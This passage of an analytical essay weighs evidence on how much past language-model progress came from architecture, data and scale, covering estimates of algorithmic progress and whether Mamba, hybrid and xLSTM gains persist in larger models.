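This argument depends heavily on the brain's algorithm being simple, and decades of neuroscience haven't found that algorithm. The brain is also complicated, so the fact that it works doesn't prove that a simple algorithm exists. Byrnes's hardware estimate looks doubtful too. If each of the brain's 100 trillion connections needs one byte, the total is 100 terabytes, far more than a gaming card can store. Byrnes calls the estimate a guess and bases it on his own theory of what the brain computes.

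Someone who doubts that language models will reach human level might also ask why another method should succeed within ten years. One answer is that researchers can now afford experiments that use as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime. One rough estimate puts this at the equivalent of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which now costs around $200,000. The commenter who gave this estimate thought that it should not, by itself, raise the chance of success within ten years above about 25 per cent.

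Byrnes's claim that imitation has a limit is also weaker now that models train on problems whose answers software can check, because they can find solutions that no person wrote. When readers debated his argument in 2025, one who worked a lot with mathematics reported that OpenAI's o3 failed more than 95 per cent of the time when asked to prove anything difficult. By April 2026 LeCun was listing theorem proving among the things AI can do.

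In the same debate, one reader pointed out that RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba all roughly match the transformer without clearly beating it, and concluded that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Another replied that the shared bottleneck could be the overall approach. Both readers would expect similar scores, so the scores can't show which of them is right.

### What AI researchers told the AAAI

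Fortune cites the AAAI's survey in support of LeCun. In the survey, 76 per cent of respondents said "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

The survey had 475 participants, of whom about 20 per cent were students. Most (67 per cent) were mainly affiliated with academia, and 19 per cent worked in corporate research. More than half were in North America. Participants chose which subjects to answer questions on, and only 31 per cent answered those on AI with a physical body, so the 76 per cent may also be based on far fewer than 475 people. Academics can't afford the largest models and might prefer to believe that new ideas matter more than scale, just as company researchers might prefer to believe in scale.

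The survey results are also old for this field. AAAI published them in March 2025, before most of the growth in reinforcement learning and before the results that METR has since measured on long software tasks. Respondents who knew of these developments might answer differently.

The question covered all current approaches, not just language models. It asked about scaling them up but not about otherwise improving them, and it did not ask for a date. A respondent could have answered "unlikely" while expecting either one more discovery in 2027 and human-level AI in 2029, or a wait until 2100.

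## How much of past progress came from better architectures

The optimists and the supporters of scale also disagree about what drove past progress. If a steady stream of better designs produced most of the progress since 2012, Mamba's small gains could be a continuation of it. If nearly all the benefit came from one large change, or from bigger computers, small gains are weak evidence that human-level AI is near. Researchers have tried to measure this by estimating how much less compute a developer now needs to match an old result, and which improvements account for the reduction.

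### An estimated 22,000-fold gain

Ho and colleagues gathered published results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023. For about 231 of them, they had all the data their method required: perplexity on a standard text collection, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training text.

They started from the Chinchilla formula, in which loss depends on the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. They then assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token count for more every year:

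N_eff = N·e^(g·(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the publication date, Y₀ is a reference year and g is a growth rate. The formula adjusts D in the same way, with a separate growth rate. Fitting the formula to the models gives the two rates that best account for newer models matching older, larger ones.

Compute is proportional to N times D, so the two rates can be combined to calculate how fast the compute needed for a given loss has fallen. In the preferred fit, it halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The median across the ten best fits was 7.8 months. Ho and colleagues extended the trend from 2014 to 2023 and estimated that compute efficiency rose by a factor of about 22,000. Researchers call such savings algorithmic progress, although this estimate also includes gains from better training text.

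Over the same nine years, the compute that developers used grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, compute supplied about 58 per cent of the combined increase from compute and algorithms. The formula has a separate term for the transformer, whose estimated benefit was equivalent to using 7.2 times as much compute, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. The 7.2-fold gain is about a fifth of all algorithmic progress on the same scale.

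Ho and colleagues call the 22,000-fold gain a naive extrapolation. No pair of models in their data shows a gain that large, and they warn that some improvements may work only in large models. The rate of progress is also in doubt. The quality of a research group's methods may be correlated with how much text it uses, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, compared the fitted benefit of extra text with experiments that hold the method fixed. His first-pass estimate is that Ho and colleagues overstate the rate by a factor of about nine. At a ninth of the rate, the gain over those nine years would be about 3-fold instead of 22,000-fold.

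### What the small improvements added

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which improvements could add up to so large a number. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one part at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
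| A newer rule for adjusting parameters (AdamW instead of SGD) | 1.67 |
| A newer way of marking token positions (rotary instead of sinusoidal) | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17 |
| A simpler rescaling formula (RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm) | 1.09 |
| A newer schedule for the size of each adjustment | under 1.05 |

Each of these gains is less than a factor of 2, and their combined effect seems to be smaller than their product. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "Retro" transformer that combined the older activation function, rescaling, position encoding and schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version needs 3.55 times less compute, but the fitted curves for the two models show only 1.33 times less. (Comparing individual training runs instead gives 2.7.) This is probably because the parts of a design work better together,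 so replacing one modern part with an old one can lose more than that part contributed on its own.

The same thing happened when Gundlach and colleagues included the change from the LSTM. The product of the separate gains was 21.7, but the modern transformer did only 7.9 times better than the LSTM at this tiny scale. They then multiplied this by published estimates for three things they had not tested: 2 for the mixture of experts (a design that splits parts of a network into many "experts" and runs only a few for each token), about 3 for better datasets, and about 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into tokens. The result is roughly 76, about 290 times smaller than the estimate of Ho and colleagues.

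### Why the transformer's advantage grows

Sanderson and colleagues (2025) suggested in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* that some improvements help only with a lot of compute. When they tested such improvements in a small model, they found no benefit or a slight loss, while other improvements helped at every scale. They thought the move from LSTMs to transformers might be one of the compute-dependent improvements.

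Gundlach and colleagues' experiments support that suggestion, since the transformer's gain over the LSTM rose from 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 to 29 at a loss of 4.4.

A short derivation shows why the gain rises. Suppose an old design A has a loss of k_A·C^(−a) above the irreducible loss, and a new design B has k_B·C^(−b) above the same floor. If A uses compute C, then B matches it with some smaller amount C_B:

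k_B·C_B^(−b) = k_A·C^(−a)

Solving for C_B gives

C_B = (k_B/k_A)^(1/b)·C^(a/b)

The compute-equivalent gain is C divided by C_B:

gain = (k_A/k_B)^(1/b)·C^(1−a/b)

If the exponents are equal, the last factor is C to the power of zero, and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger than a, the gain rises without limit as long as both curves keep their shape. For example, if a is 0.08 for the old design and b is 0.10 for the new one, the last exponent is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Every 100-fold rise in compute then multiplies the gain by 100^0.2, or about 2.5, and a ten-million-fold rise multiplies it by about 25.

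The fitted exponents are 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer, so the gain should grow as the LSTM's compute to the power 0.28, which means a 100-fold rise in compute should multiply it by 3.6. The harder loss target takes the LSTM about 100 times as much compute as the easier one, and the gain does rise from 7.9 to 29, a factor of 3.7. The Retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, close enough to the modern transformer's that a 100-fold rise in compute would increase the gain from all four later changes by only about a fifth.

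Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated the curves far beyond their experiments. At 2017 compute levels, the transformer's gain over the LSTM is a factor of about 77. It rises to 352 at the 2023 level, which they estimate at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP for a notable model.

The figure of 352 assumes that developers still divided their compute as Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020, enlarging the model much faster than the training text. With ten times the compute, a developer following this advice would use about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. The Chinchilla study of 2022 showed that the two should grow at about the same rate. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching to the Chinchilla approach gave a gain of about 1.2 times at 10²⁰ FLOP and 3.7 times at the 2023 budget. This gain also grew with compute, and it required no new architecture.

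The smaller improvements and the mixture of experts contribute another factor of 2.6, which brings the total to about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the change from LSTM to transformer accounts for 72 per cent of that total and the better division of compute for another 16 per cent, so the two scale-dependent changes together account for 88 per cent. The total is still smaller than 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, down from a factor of 290.

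This also suggests why Ho and colleagues found a gain of only 7.2 for the transformer. In their formula, the transformer's advantage hardly changes with scale. But compute rose almost every year, so the transformer's lead did too, and much of that growth would appear in the fit as general yearly progress. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents change over time. These fitted about as well as the version they chose, so we can't tell from their data which description is right.

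### How the choice of baseline changes the rate of progress

Suppose a developer adopts a modern transformer with a mixture of experts and then changes only the budget, which grows 4.1-fold a year. The model's gain over an LSTM becomes about 63 per cent larger each year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the same models' gain over an ordinary transformer without experts stays at twofold, so yearly progress by that measure is zero.

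The savings from switching to a better architecture can grow as training runs get larger, even if the architecture itself doesn't improve further. Similarly, replacing a bus with a faster train saves more hours on longer trips, even if the train never gets any faster.

Part of the past fall in the compute needed for a given result may reflect the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. That part is no reason to expect improvement over today's models, which are already transformers, yet forecasters often assume that the whole trend, about threefold a year, will continue. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) calculates from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures that efficiency at each year's largest budgets improved about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP throughout, the improvement would have been 155-fold,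 nearly all of it from the switch to the transformer.

The relevant baseline for Mamba is a well-trained current transformer, because an architecture could greatly outperform a 2016 model without improving on what developers already have.

### How much came from better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same web text, so they could not measure what better text contributes. Their revised paper cites a September 2026 experiment that directly compares the effect of better text with the effect of better recipes for building and training models. The experimenters took one published recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. The recipes started with GPT-2 and ended with OLMo-2, an open model. The experimenters then trained models on different pairings of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks,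 mostly multiple-choice.

At the largest budget, six years of better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, compared with 3.7 from better recipes over the same period. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 collection drew on the whole web, and its makers trained a classifier to select the pages most likely to improve a model.

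When the experimenters changed the data and the recipe together, the gain grew about 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would give 44-fold, so here too, improvements that look large one at a time overlap when combined.

This result is compatible with the 72 per cent. The experiment begins in 2019, when GPT-2 was already a transformer, so it leaves out the switch to transformers, the largest change in Gundlach and colleagues' account. It also measures benchmark scores, while Gundlach and colleagues used the loss on a fixed kind of web text. Choosing better training pages does little to help a model predict ordinary pages, but it can greatly improve the model's answers to exam-style questions. The transformer could easily have reduced loss by a huge amount, and better data could later have raised benchmark scores more than anything else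 did.

The two studies roughly agree that years of small changes to the transformer gave a few-fold gain at most, at the scales where anyone has publicly tested them.

Both numbers might change in larger models. Carefully chosen text may matter less, because a large model has the capacity to learn from more or less everything. Forethought points to work claiming that with enough compute it is best not to filter the data at all. Better recipes may matter more than the 3.7 figure implies, because many of them exist to keep very large training runs from failing or running out of memory, and that benefit can't be measured in a small run that would have succeeded anyway.

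### What Byrnes and Epoch AI make of it

Steven Byrnes, who thinks human-level AI needs a learning algorithm that nobody has found yet, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that better architectures, training rules and the like have made training perhaps 10 times more efficient since the transformer was found. That is about 30 per cent a year since 2018. He counts longer inputs, better data and reinforcement learning separately. He considers them all important but doesn't think they add up to an exponential trend in training efficiency.

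Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that such efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that some of this is double counting. For example, a company might buy more chips, which then spend longer waiting for one another, so the share of their computing power in use falls from 60 to 40 per cent. Engineers then do real work to get it back to 60. Anyone who counts that recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also counts all the new chips has counted the same improvement twice.

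As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small open project that matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost $73, while training GPT-2 seven years earlier cost an estimated $43,000, about 600 times as much. He suggests that cheaper hardware cut the cost by a factor of 6, better learning methods by 5, more efficient code by 2.5 and better data by 8, which multiply to 600. He chose these numbers to show that his account could fit the total, so they don't confirm that it's right.

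Byrnes says he is no expert on training language models, and he raised his estimate from a factor of 3 to 5 to a factor of 10 after readers objected. One reader pointed out that Gundlach and colleagues tested about six improvements, while the field had produced more than 40. The reader estimated that one of these, a newer rule for adjusting parameters called Muon, was worth a factor of about 2. Gundlach replied that the paper was only meant to explain progress up to the first half of 2023, and most of the improvements the reader counted came later.

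Anson Ho, lead author on the 22,000-fold estimate, now accepts much of this criticism. In a 2026 newsletter post for Epoch AI, he still guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with a range from 2 to 50, if you include training after the text-prediction stage. But he no longer thinks a flow of new algorithms explains the fall. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times more efficient, and the two models' designs are not that different.

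Ho thinks much of the progress came from better data, including text that larger models generate to train smaller ones. DistilBERT, an early model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of the compute. He thinks the rest of the progress may have come largely from scaling up a few changes such as the transformer. He isn't sure that either explanation fits the numbers.

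### Weak points in the evidence

Ho mainly objects that Gundlach and colleagues were "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". Their largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters. About 19.3 million of these store 384 numbers for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, which leaves only about 1.2 million for the recurrent part of the network.

Training that LSTM took around 10¹⁷ FLOP, by the usual rule of thumb. The fitted curve implies that an LSTM needs several times more compute to reach the harder of the two loss targets, so even the 29-fold gain probably requires a slight extrapolation, and the 352-fold gain at 10²² FLOP requires an enormous one.

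Small errors in the exponents greatly change the total gain over such a distance. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent in each direction, keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of the paper put it at 6,930, about twice the present figure. The transformer and the better division of compute still made up most of the total in every variation they tried, so that finding is more trustworthy than the size of the gains.

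A poorly tuned LSTM would exaggerate the transformer's lead. Gundlach and colleagues used the same search to find the best learning rate for both designs, and they confirmed that a two-layer LSTM did worse than a single-layer one. For most other settings they used a 2017 recipe, which corrects the LSTM through only 32 steps at a time and so gives it little direct training in connecting distant words. They concede that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the exponent, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs.

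Some of the set-up favours the LSTM instead, because every training text was 128 tokens long and the transformer does best on longer ones. Independent evidence is also mixed. A 2021 study of speech models found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs, as Gundlach and colleagues did. Several other studies, however, found that changing the architecture hardly alters the curve's exponent.

Wen and Hall (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, show how much uneven tuning can distort a comparison. Researchers had claimed that newer rules for adjusting parameters train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen and Hall tuned ten such rules with equal care, at four model sizes. The best were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion. Improvements can therefore also shrink with scale,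 so an estimate of total progress based on small-model results may be too high.

Gundlach and colleagues may have underestimated the gain from mixture of experts, which they count as a constant factor of 2. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) reports that the gain grows with compute and predicts a factor of more than 7 at 10²² FLOP, for a model that uses about 3 per cent of its experts' capacity at a time. Forethought cites another estimate, a factor of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. These estimates differ, but if either is close, the transformer was not the last change of architecture whose benefits grew with scale.

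The account stops in the middle of 2023, so it leaves out the training that taught models to reason at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues mention an estimate that this training was worth as much as ten times the pretraining compute, though each answer also takes more compute. That gain came mostly from a new way of training rather than a new architecture.

### What this history means for the three views

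Optimists can point out that the largest item on the list is a change of architecture. Counting the mixture of experts as architecture too, even at a gain of 2, raises architecture's share from 72 to 81 per cent. They can add that, in a small model, a design with a steeper curve might look ordinary or even worse than the old design. Sanderson and colleagues noticed that the improvements that needed large scale all changed the attention mechanism, which Mamba replaces.

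But the transformer was always clearly distinguishable from the LSTM in these experiments. Its gain over the LSTM was already 7.9 with only a few million parameters, while Mamba-3's gain over the transformer is about 1.2 with 1.5 billion. Mamba could still have a steeper curve, but someone would have to measure the slope to show that, and the transformer's example doesn't make it likely.

Supporters of scale can reply that most of the transformer's value appeared only because developers kept buying more compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress brought perhaps a 20-fold gain in total, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement implied by Moore's law. But if the extrapolation is roughly right, a company still using LSTMs in 2023 would have needed 352 times as much compute to keep up. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, that would have taken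 more than four years.

This history, which mostly concerns loss, offers the sceptics less support. But the large contribution of data fits Tworek's complaint that the tests resemble the models' training data. Ho shares some of that worry but thinks it should lower estimates of progress only a little, since models carry some of what they learn over to new tasks.

None of the three views gives much support to the idea that small gains in architecture compound into a large one. Even if they multiplied in full, it would take about 32 successive 1.2-fold gains to equal the transformer's estimated 352-fold gain. When Gundlach and colleagues combined four real improvements, they got less than a quarter of the expected gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

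## Whether the gains last in large models

The estimate that switching to Mamba-3 is equivalent to using about 1.2 times the compute comes from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. The transformer's estimated lead over the LSTM grew from a factor of 7.9 in tiny models to hundreds in large ones. If Mamba's lead grew like that, today's small benchmark gains could be an early sign of much larger gains in bigger models. But the lead could also stay constant or disappear as models grow.

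### Rankings that changed with size

Before Mamba existed, researchers at Google had found that the best architecture in small models is often not the best in large ones. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) compared ten architectures by training more than 100 models with between 15 million and 40 billion parameters. They trained every model on the same web text for the same number of steps, then fitted a line to each architecture's performance against compute.

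One of the ten was the Evolved Transformer, which an automated search had designed. At the smallest size, its loss was 2.45, slightly better than the ordinary transformer's 2.47. At the largest size, its loss was 1.55, worse than the transformer's 1.49, even though the Evolved Transformer used a little more compute.

The Performer, which approximates attention, is more like Mamba because its compute grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Its fitted slope was 0.25, compared with 0.54 for the ordinary transformer, the steepest of all. When both grew from about 220 million to 740 million parameters, the transformer's loss fell from 1.75 to 1.61 and the Performer's only from 2.23 to 2.16.

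These slopes can mislead, however, because a single poorly configured large model can make a good design look as if it doesn't scale. The Switch Transformer, an early mixture of experts, had a slope of just 0.23, yet later studies have found a gain of at least 2 from mixtures of experts. Tay and colleagues warn that they had scaled up their largest Switch model badly.

### Mamba with 8 billion parameters

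Nvidia ran a much larger test of Mamba itself. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024), including Mamba's inventors, Dao and Gu, trained a transformer, a Mamba and a Mamba-2, each with about 8 billion parameters, on the same 1.1 trillion tokens. They used the same training settings for all three because smaller trials had suggested that similar settings suit both transformers and Mamba models.

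The two Mamba models matched the transformer on five common tests but did far worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. With five worked examples in the prompt, the transformer scored 46.3 per cent, Mamba-2 29.2 and Mamba 28.0. Random guessing among the four options would give 25 per cent.

The Mamba models seem to have stored as much knowledge as the transformer. When the researchers left the options out of the prompt and checked which answer text the model assigned the highest probability, Mamba scored 39.3 per cent and the transformer 39.2. So the Mamba models probably had trouble connecting the right answer to its letter, which attention does easily.

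More training mostly solved this problem. After 3.5 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 was only 1.4 points behind the transformer on MMLU, and it averaged 54.7 per cent over 12 standard tests to the transformer's 53.2. But exact recall didn't improve. The transformer could look up numbers almost perfectly in phone books of up to 4,096 tokens, the length it had trained on. Even with the longer training, Mamba-2 began to make mistakes after about 500 tokens, often giving a number that shared several digits with the right one.

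Waleffe and colleagues also trained a hybrid with 24 Mamba-2 layers, 4 attention layers and 28 simple layers that process each token separately. It beat the transformer on all 12 tests, with an average score of 55.8 per cent. After further training on long texts, a version of it could look up numbers in a phone book of more than 150,000 tokens. The researchers predicted that the hybrid would generate text up to eight times as fast as the transformer after a long input, and at about the same speed after a short one.

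These results show that Mamba layers work in models of a useful size. But they cover only one size, so we can't tell from them whether the lead grows with compute.

### Fitted curves for hybrids

To measure whether the gains last, researchers have to train each architecture at several sizes. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a transformer, a pure Gated DeltaNet model and a hybrid with three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. The team trained each architecture at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and measured the loss of each model at five points in training, from 10 to 160 tokens per parameter.

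The comparison was fair to the transformer because all three designs used the same text and training settings, and the starting point was Olmo 3, an open transformer from the Allen Institute for AI.

Merrill and colleagues then fitted the Chinchilla formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to each architecture. α sets how fast loss falls as parameters (N) are added, and β how fast it falls with more text (D). If a developer divides compute optimally between parameters and text, the reducible loss (L − E) is proportional to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α+β). The last column gives the size of this power, calculated from the published values of α and β.

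| Architecture | α | β | Combined exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.115 |
| Hybrid | 0.226 | 0.219 | 0.111 |
| Pure Gated DeltaNet | 0.183 | 0.227 | 0.101 |

The hybrid's lead over the transformer would keep growing, as the transformer's lead over the LSTM did, only if the hybrid had a larger combined exponent than the transformer. Its combined exponent is slightly smaller, and the differences in α and β are too small to distinguish from chance.

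The clearest difference was in B, the coefficient that sets how much text a model needs. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, B was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid. The transformer therefore needs about 1.8 times as much text, or (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), to reduce the data term to the same level, and this factor is the same at every scale.

The team's own projections point somewhat more towards a growing lead. The team projects that the hybrid would need 1.3 times less text than the transformer to reach a fixed target loss at 1 billion parameters, 1.7 times less at 7 billion and 1.9 times less at 70 billion. But the growth is levelling off, and most of it is at sizes larger than those used to fit the curves. At 10²² FLOP, the hybrid's projected loss is 0.042 lower than the transformer's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher, so the curves alone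 don't establish that the hybrid is ahead at that scale.

A full-sized training run provides better evidence that the gains last in large models. A 7-billion-parameter hybrid was trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens, using roughly 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP, about 250 times as much as the largest Mamba-3 test. The hybrid reached the same loss on web text as Olmo 3, a transformer of nearly the same size, with 35 per cent fewer tokens, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.5. It reached the same MMLU score with 49 per cent fewer tokens, a gain of about 2.

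The gain is real and commercially valuable. If compute grows 3.5-fold a year, however, a factor of 1.5 is worth only about four months.

On other tests, after the main stage of training, the hybrid was 3.7 points ahead in mathematics and 2.5 points behind in code. It led in both after a further stage, but for that stage the team had also doubled the batch size (the amount of text processed between parameter adjustments) and slightly changed the data. On a test with inputs of about 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 85.0 and the transformer 70.9. That gap shrank from about 14 points to 6 when both models used the same method of adapting to long texts.

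### How Mamba did in the same experiments

Merrill and colleagues chose Gated DeltaNet after also testing Mamba-2, which did worse. Pure Mamba-2 fell behind the transformer at most sizes, especially the larger ones. A hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention beat the transformer at most sizes, but its lead did not grow with compute. At 1 billion parameters the hybrid was worse, scoring 0.698 bits per byte on test text against the transformer's 0.682 (lower is better).

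It also seems to contradict Nvidia's results, in which a Mamba-2 hybrid clearly won at 8 billion parameters. The two teams used different proportions of attention, different data and different amounts of training. The disagreement suggests that such details can matter as much as the choice between Mamba-2 and attention.

Neither experiment included Mamba-3. In tests by Lahoti and colleagues, the best version of Mamba-3 kept a nearly constant lead over the transformer, with a loss 0.024 to 0.028 lower at every model size. A constant gap would result if Mamba-3, like the Olmo hybrid, learned a little more from each token. But because every model trained on the same amount of text, these results can't show what happens when a developer increases model size and the amount of text together.

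### A theory of why the saving might be constant

Merrill and colleagues suggest why a better architecture might save a fixed share of the training text. They assume that predicting text consists of many separate tasks. The kth most common task comes up with a probability proportional to k^(−(s+1)), where s is a positive number that depends on the text. A model learns a task after training on T examples of it.

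After D tokens, the model has seen about D·k^(−(s+1)) examples of task k, leaving out a constant factor. It has therefore learned every task up to

k = (D/T)^(1/(s+1))

The tasks it hasn't learned make up a share of the text proportional to k^(−s), so the remaining loss is proportional to

(D/T)^(−s/(s+1))

The exponent depends only on s, a property of the text. An architecture that suits more of the tasks needs fewer examples on average, which lowers T. Halving T has the same effect as doubling the amount of text, whether the model trains on a billion tokens or a trillion.

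If this theory were complete, no architecture could have a steeper curve than another, yet Gundlach and colleagues found a steeper one for the transformer than for the LSTM. So either the theory leaves out something that held the LSTM back, or the exponents they measured, which come from tiny models, are misleading. The theory also doesn't easily explain one of Merrill and colleagues' results. Their Gated DeltaNet without negative factors scaled about as well as the full version, even though researchers believe it can express fewer tasks. Merrill and colleagues present the theory as a plausible explanation and warn against reading much into its exact numbers.

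### The strongest case for a design without attention

The best evidence for a pure alternative is for xLSTM, a modernised LSTM. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 380 xLSTM models and 292 transformers for *xLSTM Scaling Laws*. The models had between 80 million and 7 billion parameters and were trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. The largest run used about 30,000 times as much compute as the smallest. xLSTM had a lower loss than the transformers for every amount of compute in that range.

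Most of that advantage seems to come from xLSTMs using less compute per token. When Beck and colleagues picked the best model size for each compute budget, xLSTMs and transformers of the same size had about the same loss, but the same budget could train a larger xLSTM.

The size of this advantage therefore depends on the length of the training texts, which was 8,192 tokens in the main experiments. Attention over n tokens takes roughly n/(12d) times as much arithmetic as the rest of a transformer, where d is how many numbers represent each token. At 8,192 tokens, attention adds nearly 90 per cent to the rest of the arithmetic in a small model with d = 768, but only 17 per cent in a model with d = 4,096, which is typical at 7 billion parameters. This part of xLSTM's advantage should shrink as models get larger if text length stays fixed. It would grow if developers trained on longer texts,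 as Beck and colleagues found.

The comparison also favours xLSTM in several ways. Its inventors ran the experiments, and both designs used a training recipe derived from an earlier xLSTM model. The transformers followed the design of Llama 2, from 2023, and had none of the more efficient forms of attention that many developers now use. Beck and colleagues measured only loss, so we can't tell from their results whether xLSTM shares Mamba's trouble with looking things up. Even so, a design without attention kept its lead as compute grew more than 10,000-fold, which earlier critics of such designs might not have expected.

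### Two warnings about extrapolating

Developers often train a model on much more text than is optimal for its training budget, because a small, heavily trained model is cheaper to run. This could reduce a new architecture's lead. *Complex KDA* (2026) studies Kimi Delta Attention, a relative of Gated DeltaNet. It reports that the advantage of recurrent and hybrid models over the transformer declined in small models trained this way. The decline was not clear in the fitted exponents, and the experiments stopped at 1.7 billion parameters and 50 billion tokens. The decline also isn't universal, since Olmo Hybrid kept a clear lead at nearly 800 tokens per parameter.

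Fitted floors are just as hard to trust. *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) introduces a hybrid called SambaY. When its designers increased compute, SambaY's fitted curve had the lowest floor of the designs compared, 0.58, which would mean a lasting advantage at very large scale. But when they kept the model size fixed and increased only the amount of training text, the transformer's floor was about 1.82, nearly the same as the hybrids'. They concluded that the transformer could eventually catch up, though more slowly. Researchers can't locate a floor precisely from models that are still far above it, so a lower fitted floor is weak evidence that an architecture will win.

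### Why hybrids keep some attention

Attention takes a lot of computing, but developers don't remove all of it because a fixed-size memory can't reliably keep every detail of a long text. A few attention layers are enough to look the details up. When Waleffe and colleagues varied the share of attention layers in small models, loss was lowest at only about 8 per cent.

Lahoti and colleagues tested how much attention layers add to Mamba-3. On SWDE and FDA, the two tests of extracting facts from documents, the basic Mamba-3 trailed the transformer by 20 to 35 points. A hybrid with one attention layer for every five Mamba-3 layers scored 58.5 on SWDE and 65.9 on FDA, 7 to 10 points ahead of the transformer. This is why Mamba-3's designers expect hybrids to prevail. The version of Mamba in the hybrid seemed to matter less, since one built with Mamba-2 scored 58.2 and 71.0.

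Mixing the layers can also produce abilities that neither kind has alone. Merrill and colleagues gave small models a task in which a program repeatedly changes which entry of a list a variable points to. The model must follow the changes, which is hard for a transformer, and then look up and report the final entry, which is hard for a recurrent network. The hybrid stayed almost perfect as the task got longer, while the pure transformer and the pure recurrent network, Gated DeltaNet, both got worse.

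The attention layers that remain in a hybrid also limit how much memory it can save. For a text of 32,000 tokens, one attention layer of a common memory-saving type stores about 128 megabytes, and a Gated DeltaNet layer stores about 1. Replacing three of four such attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers reduces the total from 512 megabytes to about 131. Nearly all of that is in the remaining attention layer, so a better fixed-memory layer could hardly reduce the total further. A developer could instead keep all four attention layers and restrict three of them to the latest 4,096 tokens, as in Olmo 3. They would then store about 176 megabytes, so the hybrid's advantage over this kind of transformer is much smaller.

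### What large developers have adopted

Hybrids are now used outside research. Merrill and colleagues list Nvidia's Nemotron-H, Kimi Linear, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5 among recent examples. These models have up to 9 billion parameters active for each token and were trained on up to 36 trillion tokens. Lahoti and colleagues add a model from Tencent's Hunyuan team. The Kimi and Qwen hybrids use versions of Gated DeltaNet, a competitor to Mamba, so a good part of this adoption is not Mamba's own success.

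According to Lahoti and colleagues, large hybrid models match the quality of pure transformers and run much more efficiently. Developers therefore seem to be choosing hybrids mainly to save money on long texts. Matching transformers' quality is a much weaker claim than having a growing lead over them, and even equal quality is hard to check when data and training change along with the architecture. Merrill and colleagues say there is still no consensus that the benefits justify the cost and risk of switching, partly because controlled comparisons at large scale are missing.

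The Chinese developer MiniMax, by contrast, reportedly returned to full attention after building a large model on linear attention, a family of layers with a fixed memory like Mamba's. This could be a reasonable choice. Waleffe and colleagues' hybrids matched or beat the transformer on most long texts, but they had trouble with three tests that required combining information from several documents, which people often use AI systems to do.

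### Sparse attention as a rival

Developers can also make long texts cheaper to process without giving up attention. Sparse attention compares each token with only a selection of the earlier ones. Verdict, a business publication, describes a version that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in late 2025. A small indexer that uses little computing power scores all the earlier tokens, and the model then applies full attention to those with the highest scores. DeepSeek said that this caused little loss of quality, and the company roughly halved its prices.

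Suppose that scoring a token takes a fiftieth as much compute as attending to it, and that the model attends to 2,000 tokens at each step. After 100,000 tokens, full attention uses 100,000 units of compute per step. The sparse version uses 2,000 units for scoring and 2,000 for attention, so full attention uses 25 times as much. After a million tokens, the sparse version uses 22,000 units per step and full attention uses a million, about 45 times as much. The saving can never exceed a factor of 50, because the indexer still has to score every earlier token.

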